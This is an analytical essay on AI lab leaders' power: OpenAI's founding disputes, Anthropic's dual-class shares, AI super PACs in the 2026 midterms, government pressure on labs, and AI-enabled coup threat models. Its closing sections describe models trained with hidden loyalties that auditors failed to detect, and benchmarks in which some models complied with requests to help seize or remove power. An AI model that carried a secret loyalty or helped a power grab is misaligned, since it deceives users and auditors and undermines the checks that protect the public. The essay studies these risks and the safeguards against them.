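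The verdict therefore adds nothing to what the documents show about anyone's motives. Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. This matches the 2017 emails, though it also suited his defence. Brockman, who had wondered what would get him to $1 billion, testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, told Axios that the motive was power and that he doubted love of humanity drove any of them.

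Musk's aims are no easier to establish. In February 2025, while his suit was pending, a group led by xAI offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, and he texted Zuckerberg to ask whether he would join the bid. Zuckerberg did not join, and OpenAI's board turned the offer down. Such an offer could have come from a donor who thought the charity was selling its assets too cheaply and wanted to force up the price, or from a competitor who had wanted to run the company since 2017.

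### How Anthropic divides control

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. On 26 October 2026 the company filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing shows how its founders intend to keep control afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describe five classes of stock:

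| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F, a single share | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
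| E | Employees | Certain specified protections only |

According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Such arrangements are common, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But Anthropic's founders would hold an unusually large share of the votes for the size of their stake. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Without the special share, they would have a limited say, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out.

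The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so the Amodeis would need support from two of the other five. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If exactly three stayed, two of them could decide most votes. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

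The trust is a check on the founders. Its trustees, who may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elect a majority of the board, and the founders' share normally determines the rest. Four of the five trustee seats are filled: by Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees do not manage the company or set its strategy. If they thought Dario Amodei was misusing his position, they would have to act through the directors they had chosen, who could dismiss him. The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended, so how hard they are to amend matters as much as the current trustees' independence.

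The best argument for this structure is that shareholders who want quick profits may push a company to cut safety research or release a dangerous model, and Anthropic's shareholders could not force it to do either. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Giving it away would weaken their financial incentive to take risks, but they would also lose less if they governed badly, because they could keep 50.1% of the votes while other people owned nearly all of the company.

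Control of Anthropic would still be less personal than Zuckerberg's control of Meta, but nobody knows how the trust would fare in a serious conflict. OpenAI's directors also had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last when staff and a large investor sided with him. Anthropic, too, depends on skilled staff and wealthy partners. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), employees' Class E shares were meant to give them tie-breaking votes on some issues. A threat to leave, like the one OpenAI's staff made in 2023, would probably give them more influence than those votes.

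### Two networks of super PACs

Leaders of AI companies also spent money on the 2026 midterms, mostly to try to influence how Congress and the states regulate AI. Two networks of super PACs, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, did most of the spending on congressional races.

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm owns part of OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna are also among the group's largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law on AI that overrides state laws.

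Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to oppose it. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but if Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

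AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That is about a sixth of what Musk alone gave to political groups for the same elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports other estimates for the sector that run into the hundreds of millions. Those estimates may be higher partly because they include money that groups raised but did not spend, and money for state races.

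Meta has concentrated on the states. In 2025 it set up a super PAC for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for the rest of the country. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company was putting $65 million into state elections. This is company money, unlike the donations from OpenAI's Brockman, who gave his own. Meta says a patchwork of state laws would hold back American AI.

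### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent the most on the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win the seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. By either count, the race accounted for more than 40% of the networks' spending on all the primaries.

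Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had kept its main target out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on it. Public First lost despite spending almost twice as much as its opponent, but as with Musk's spending in Texas, the defeat does not show that the money had no effect.

The spending against Bores may have been meant to deter other legislators as well as to influence who won the seat. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a super PAC through which cryptocurrency companies spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted to regulate them and reward those who did not. A legislator in another state considering an AI bill can see what happened to Bores and decide to work on something else. That would affect policy without showing up in an election result. The publicity could also have had the opposite effect, by making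 opposition from AI companies a reason to vote for a candidate.

### The November results

After the primaries, both networks became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Campaign finance specialists told Sledge that the donors had noticed how unpopular AI had become, particularly because of data centres and fears about jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending in a safe seat rarely changes who wins, so the money was probably meant to earn the goodwill of people who would be in Congress anyway.

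Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million, its most in any competitive race, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans did badly everywhere that year, and Public First had itself supported some of the losing candidates.

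Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, referring to a campaign whose leading donors included the president of his own company. If he meant that the spending had failed to win the public over, the ballot measures support him. Only a vote on a bill will show whether it made members of Congress more reluctant to regulate AI.

### Whose interests the rules would serve

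Leading the Future's donors argue that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies down and help China. People with no stake in AI companies can find this persuasive, because a model released in one state is available in all of them and Congress usually regulates trade between states. The argument is weaker because Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have restrained the states while putting little in place of their laws. Overriding state laws before passing a federal one would leave AI companies with very few rules, which would also cost their owners and investors the least.

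Critics also accuse Anthropic of self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that it was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting rules written for an industry's benefit. The argument is that a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests whose cost would ruin a start-up. Strict rules would also benefit a company that markets itself as careful.

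The text of the laws in dispute counts against the strongest versions of both complaints. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by The Paypers. Start-ups below that line do not have to comply, so the law does not crush them or shield Anthropic from them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have to comply. The public record is consistent with Anthropic sincerely wanting a rule that burdens it while preferring the version that burdens its competitors more. It is also consistent with Anthropic simply believing what it says about the dangers of AI.

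### The government's power over the labs

Anthropic's founders have protected themselves from their shareholders, but they have clashed with the government. In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei refused to drop the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. As with Starlink near Crimea, the company's refusal was both a matter of conscience and a limit on what a government could do, though this time the government had other suppliers.

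The government intervened more drastically that summer. A June executive order asked AI companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, under a framework it called voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not offer again until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes these events. The executive order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its most advanced models for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat a request as optional.

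The government may have had good reasons, since advanced models can help with cyberattacks and other serious crimes. Retaliation is also possible, because Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration and funded a group that opposed the administration's allies in the industry, but there is no public proof of it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

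Either way, the order came from officials, whom founders cannot overrule however large their voting share. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. With bills of that size, it cannot go long without selling its best models.

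## What the cases share and what they imply about AI lab leaders

The table below compares the main cases. Founder control includes control that an owner bought. The table lists an effect only if someone measured it, so a bill's defeat counts only if someone separated the executive's influence from other causes.

| Case | Lever | Aim | Founder control | Legal standing | Measured effect | What limited it |
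|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk at Twitter and X, from 2022 | Feed ranking, content rules | Freer speech, by his account | Yes | Mostly lawful; French criminal investigation | Daily users' views moved right by about 0.04–0.06 SD | Users who left |
| Musk's election money, 2024 and 2026 | Money | Elect Republicans | Not needed | Lawful, except for disputed payments to petition signers | None | Voters in 2026 |
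| Musk and the December 2024 spending bill | Posts on X | Defeat the bill | Yes | Lawful | None | House members, who rejected the replacement he backed |
| Musk at DOGE, 2025 | Government post | Cut federal spending | Not needed | Contested in court | Reporters confirmed a small fraction of the claimed savings | Time limit on his post, trouble at Tesla, slow court rulings |
| Musk and Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Network access | Avoid nuclear war, by his account | Yes | No known breach of law | None | Nobody at the time; later, paid contracts |
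| Facebook's voting reminder, 2010 | Messages to users | Raise turnout | Yes | Lawful | Turnout up 0.39 points among those who saw it | Press scrutiny |
| Zuckerberg's election grants, 2020 | Money | Help election offices | Not needed | Lawful | No detectable change in turnout or party share | State bans |
| Meta's news blocks, 2021 and 2023 | Content rules | Avoid paying publishers | Yes | Lawful | Canadian publishers' engagement down 85% | Canada's refusal to change its law |
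| Meta's new rules and settlement, 2025 | Content rules, money | Disputed: conviction, business or fear of Trump | Yes | Lawful | Mistaken removals down by about half | Little so far |
| Uber and Proposition 22, 2020 | Messages to users, money | Keep drivers as contractors | No | Lawful; drivers sued | None | Courts, on a minor point |
| Google in Brazil, 2023 | Messages to users | Stop a bill on platforms | Yes, though its founders no longer run it | Contested; no charges | None | A regulator's order, later a court ruling |
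| Telegram, 2023–2026 | Messages to users | Oppose laws; accuse France during an election | Yes | Contested in Brazil | None | Brazil's Supreme Court |
| TikTok, 2024 | Messages to users | Stop a forced sale | No | Lawful | None | Congress |
| Bezos at the *Washington Post*, from 2024 | Newsroom ownership | Rebuild trust, by his account | Yes | Lawful | About 325,000 cancelled subscriptions | Subscribers |
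| The Ellisons at CBS and CNN, from 2025 | Newsroom ownership | Disputed: belief or official favour | Yes | Lawful; states contested one merger | None | Staff objections, the states' lawsuit |
| xAI's changes to Grok, 2025 | A chatbot's answers | Less "woke" answers | Yes | Lawful as far as known | Answers moved right on over half of 41 questions | Users who noticed, unpredictable results |
| AI leaders' super PACs, 2026 | Money | Shape AI regulation | Not needed | Lawful | None | Voters' dislike of AI |

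Musk accounts for six of the table's 17 rows and most of its party politics. Without him, the typical case is a company using its product to oppose a law that would cost it money, or an owner trying to avoid trouble with a president. Conclusions about technology executives in general therefore depend heavily on one atypical executive.

Researchers measured the effect on opinions or voting in only three of the cases. They found small effects from X and Facebook's reminder, and detected no effect from Zuckerberg's grants. Persuading people is hard, even for someone who controls what they read. Executives got quicker results when they didn't need to persuade anyone. Canadian publishers lost most of their engagement because Meta blocked their links. If Reuters' sources are right, Ukrainian units near Kherson lost their connection because Musk told an engineer to cut it.

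Founder control is common in the table, but companies could act without it. Uber and TikTok had no founder in charge, and Twitter banned Trump under Jack Dorsey, a co-founder without voting control. A law that threatens the whole business gives ordinary managers and shareholders the same reason to fight it as a founder. Founder control matters more for decisions that outside shareholders would resist, such as keeping X on the same course while it lost at least half its value.

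Most of the conduct was public. The few secret acts are more worrying than their number suggests, because secrecy delays any public response. People could answer Musk's posts the same day, but they didn't learn of the reported order at Kherson for almost three years.

### Where no analogy is needed

These cases are stronger evidence about AI lab leaders than evidence about a different group would usually be, because some of the executives control AI labs. Musk controls the company that makes Grok, Zuckerberg controls Meta and its AI models, and Page and Brin control Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Musk's promise to fix a chatbot's political answer by morning is therefore direct evidence about an AI lab leader.

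The Google case needs more care because nobody has shown that Page, Brin or the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, personally chose to put the link on the Brazilian home page. The table contains little about Sam Altman, Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis. For Altman and Amodei, the OpenAI emails, Anthropic's share structure and the 2026 donations are better evidence than anything Bezos or Durov did.

Even for Musk and Zuckerberg, predicting a power grab from past conduct means inferring one kind of act from another, because nearly everything in the table was lawful influence. A donor who spends $290 million on an election still leaves the decision to voters, while someone who attempts a power grab is trying to take it away from them and could go to prison.

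Several owners were also giving in to a government. Zuckerberg in 2025, Bezos in 2024 and Paramount's former owners all did what Trump wanted or might have wanted. This is poor evidence that they would seize power themselves. It is more relevant to the danger that a president could get an AI company's help with a power grab by threatening its owner's other interests. The record here is also mixed, because Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms and went to court.

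### Executives who held back

All these cases are known because a company or its owner used power, so the table cannot show how common this behaviour is. It would look the same whether every owner of a large platform behaved this way or only one in fifty did. To find out, someone would have to list everyone with comparable power and count those who used it. Nobody has published such a count, but some executives clearly held back.

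In January 2017, days after Trump restricted travel from seven mostly Muslim countries, Google employees discussed changing the company's search pages to help users donate to pro-immigration groups and contact lawmakers. Brin had joined a protest against the order at San Francisco's airport, so at least one of the company's leaders shared their opposition to it. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the emails in 2018, Google said it had never carried out any of the suggestions.

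Gabe Newell reportedly owns about half of Valve, whose online games shop, Steam, has more than 100 million users a month. He is not known to have used it to back a candidate or fight a law. Evan Spiegel and his co-founder have firmer control of Snap than Zuckerberg has of Meta, because Snap's public shares carry no votes. Snapchat has helped young people register to vote without favouring a party. In June 2020 Snap did stop promoting Trump's account, saying it would not amplify people who incited racial violence, but it left the account up.

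Bezos is an example of both restraint and interference. He left the *Post*'s editors alone for a decade, including four years under a president who hated the paper, and then blocked an endorsement. His case suggests that restraint depends on circumstances as well as character, and that a leader's good record may not last once the leader has more to lose by keeping it.

Selection also hides misconduct. An owner who had tilted a feed slightly and told nobody would look exactly like one who had held back.

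### How far such evidence can raise a small probability

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of AI lab leaders would attempt a power grab if they had the chance, and that 90% of those leaders and 60% of the rest would at some point use their company for political ends. Among 1,000 leaders, 20 would attempt a power grab given the chance. Of those 20, 18 would use their company for political ends, as would 588 of the other 980. A leader who does so therefore has an 18 in 606 chance, or about 3%, of being someone who would attempt a power grab.

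Now take rarer conduct, which half of the would-be usurpers show and only 10% of the others. That gives 10 people against 98, so the chance rises to 10 in 108, or about 9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of usurpers who show the conduct ÷ share of others who show it)

The starting odds are 2 to 98. Observing the common conduct multiplies them by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), and observing the rarer conduct multiplies them by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1).

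Nobody knows the true percentages, but the example shows why the rarer conduct is stronger evidence, even though fewer usurpers show it. Lobbying, donating and fighting a hostile law are so common among executives that they barely help pick out the dangerous ones. It would help more to look for conduct that ordinary ambitious people avoid, such as lying to colleagues about who controls a system or insisting on control that nobody could take back. Musk's terms at OpenAI in 2017 are perhaps the nearest known example, though he said his control would be temporary.

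Never using a company politically, despite having the chance, is also evidence about a leader. With the same numbers, such a leader would have about a 0.5% chance of being a would-be usurper, a quarter of the starting figure.

Treating five donations as five separate signs would count the same evidence several times, because the same wealth and opinions lie behind all five. If each donation multiplied the odds by 1.5, the chance would wrongly rise to 13%.

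If ten leaders each had an independent 3% chance of making an attempt, the chance that at least one would try would be about 26%. It is therefore consistent to worry about the group and still think that any particular leader is very probably harmless.

### From influence to a power grab

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, said in an interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, that Musk's changes to Grok suggest company leaders will probably use AI to gain a little more influence whenever they can. He is much less sure that any of them would do something egregious, such as attempting a power grab. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He explains it by supposing that two doubtful steps have perhaps a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%, and wonders whether the figure should be higher because either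 a company or a president might try.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has written a scenario in which a chief executive takes over. The nonprofit assumes that this executive is power-hungry and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. The table gives some evidence that technology executives want more influence, but very little that they would overthrow a government.

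But someone who seizes power may not be unusually power-hungry. Davidson and colleagues point out that a person might do it because they believe a catastrophe would follow otherwise. Milder forms of that reasoning are common in these cases. Brockman and Sutskever feared an AI dictatorship under Hassabis, and Musk says he funded Republicans to prevent a permanent one-party state.

### Which limits depend on human cooperation

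Users left X, readers cancelled their *Post* subscriptions, voters rejected many of Musk's candidates and judges ruled against DOGE. These groups had some power over the executives because the executives needed other people's money, attention, votes or obedience. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove that need.

*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI systems could do such work, a small group would no longer have to convince all those people that its plans were acceptable. Strikes would also be less effective, because people would have no valuable labour to withhold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to government, where automating key functions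 could reduce the number of people a would-be ruler has to win over.

Customers look like the weakest protection, because they can punish an owner who wants their business, but someone seizing a state may not want it. Tesla's falling profit helped bring Musk back from Washington only because he still cared about Tesla.

Staff can stop an order as soon as it is given by refusing to carry it out. In 1973 Richard Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, though the next official in line did it. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had enough power to overturn the board's decision to fire the chief executive, and they used it to bring him back. At SpaceX, the reported order at Kherson needed only a few engineers to carry it out. AI that could write and run all of a company's software might remove the need for any engineers,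 so staff refusal is the limit on leaders' power that AI companies could lose first.

Courts and elections also depend on cooperation. A court judgment takes effect because officials, banks and company employees act on it. A defeated president leaves office because soldiers and civil servants start taking orders from someone else. If AI systems loyal to one person held those posts, that person could have them ignore a court ruling or an election result.

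One limit in the table, Musk's incomplete control over what Grok wrote, did not depend on anyone's consent. An unreliable model is harder to use for political ends, but this protection weakens as companies get better at making AI do what they intend, which they have good reasons to want.

### Secret loyalties

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its users, auditors or others it affects. The loyalty may activate only after a trigger, such as a password, or the model may look for opportunities in every conversation. The model may have one planned action, such as inserting a certain flaw into code, or it may choose its own ways to help that actor.

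The agenda uses Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions to illustrate what such behaviour could look like. If xAI's explanation is true, nobody intended the searches, so they do not meet the definition. Grok also displayed them. The February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump comes closer, because an employee wrote it on purpose and xAI had not announced it, but it was crude and soon found.

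A loyalty trained into a model would be harder to find. In an experiment that the agenda describes, Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model, to favour one actor under particular conditions. Auditors with realistic access could study only the models' answers, and they could not tell these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. These loyalties were narrow, and it is still unknown whether anyone could build a model that chose for itself when and how to serve the actor it was secretly loyal to.

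Davidson raises several practical obstacles on AXRP. Somebody might run a new test on a stored copy of the model years later and expose the plot. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised systems, and making all of them secretly answer to one person might be impossible. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, added that an executive who had taught a model to deceive everyone else would have to wonder whether it was deceiving the executive too. Davidson finds this less reassuring, because the company could keep some tests that it had never taught the model to pass. But he accepts that fear of losing control of AI might make a company slower to put it in charge of weapons.

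The agenda recommends that AI companies restrict access to the training process for everyone, including executives. But a founder who controls the company can dismiss the people who enforce the restriction.

### Whether AI systems would refuse

AI systems could be built to disobey, as the people they replace might have. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to act, asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. It says that to judge whether someone is seeking power legitimately, Claude should consider whether the methods are fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

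Models vary widely in how they respond to such requests. In March 2026, *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Hall, tested five models on 138 scenarios drawn from the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half of them, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall then asked for routine changes to software with a plainly repressive purpose, such as a database for scoring citizens' loyalty, all five models complied almost every time.

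*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests about gaining or removing power. When the user wanted to take power from someone else, the models refused 23.6% of the time on average. They refused 13.8% of these requests when one individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would, so they still helped with most requests to disempower a society. The requests named no illegal methods, and some were set in fiction, so helping was not always wrong. The models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which is mildly encouraging because an automated power grab would consist largely of AI systems instructing one another.

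Both tests used the versions of the models available to ordinary customers. Hall points out that a lab leader who could change a model at will might gain tremendous power that no conversation with the public version would reveal. A Lawfare article similarly objects to thinking of Claude as a good person, because the real power lies with the company that builds and configures it. Anthropic can instruct Claude to refuse Anthropic, but it could also train the next model differently. The instruction is a good safeguard against an executive who has to use the existing model, but it works against one who controls the training only while that training still needs people who would object.

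### Whether other powerful people would stop it

A successful power grab would take power away from most of the people who hold it, so they have a strong reason to prevent one. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason for optimism. Davidson and colleagues add that even the most powerful leaders should want strong protections as long as none of them knows who would win. Musk's co-founders did roughly this in 2017, when they refused to give him control of OpenAI.

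People with a common interest do not always act on it. Meta, Disney and Paramount each settled with Trump separately, though media companies would probably have been safer if all of them had fought. Coups can succeed for a similar reason. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that officers mostly try to end up on the winning side. A small group that captures a radio station and announces victory can therefore win even if most of the army would prefer the old government, because no officer knows what the others will do. If every leader expects the others to grab power, some may also try to do it first out of fear.

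Agreements made in advance could ease this problem. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments should buy it from several companies. Davidson suggests that one company's system could operate a military robot while another's could shut it down. The companies could also check each other's models for secret loyalties. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons, partly because soldiers have to operate them and partly because each army has several suppliers. If machines replace the soldiers, having several suppliers will matter even more.

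Rivals with comparable AI are thus the check most likely to survive, since they can resist a would-be ruler without help from that person's staff, customers or voters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power. That protection would fail if one company automated its research first and pulled far ahead of the others. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but thinks the lead might never appear, because AI's abilities could reach a ceiling or competitors could catch up.

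Governments are the other obvious check on an AI company, as Anthropic found in June 2026. But a president whose officials can make a company withdraw its best models can also press it for systems that obey him. Davidson thinks a president would face fewer technical obstacles to getting such systems than a chief executive would. A chief executive would have to hide a model's loyalty, but a president could claim that the army's machines should obey him as commander-in-chief.
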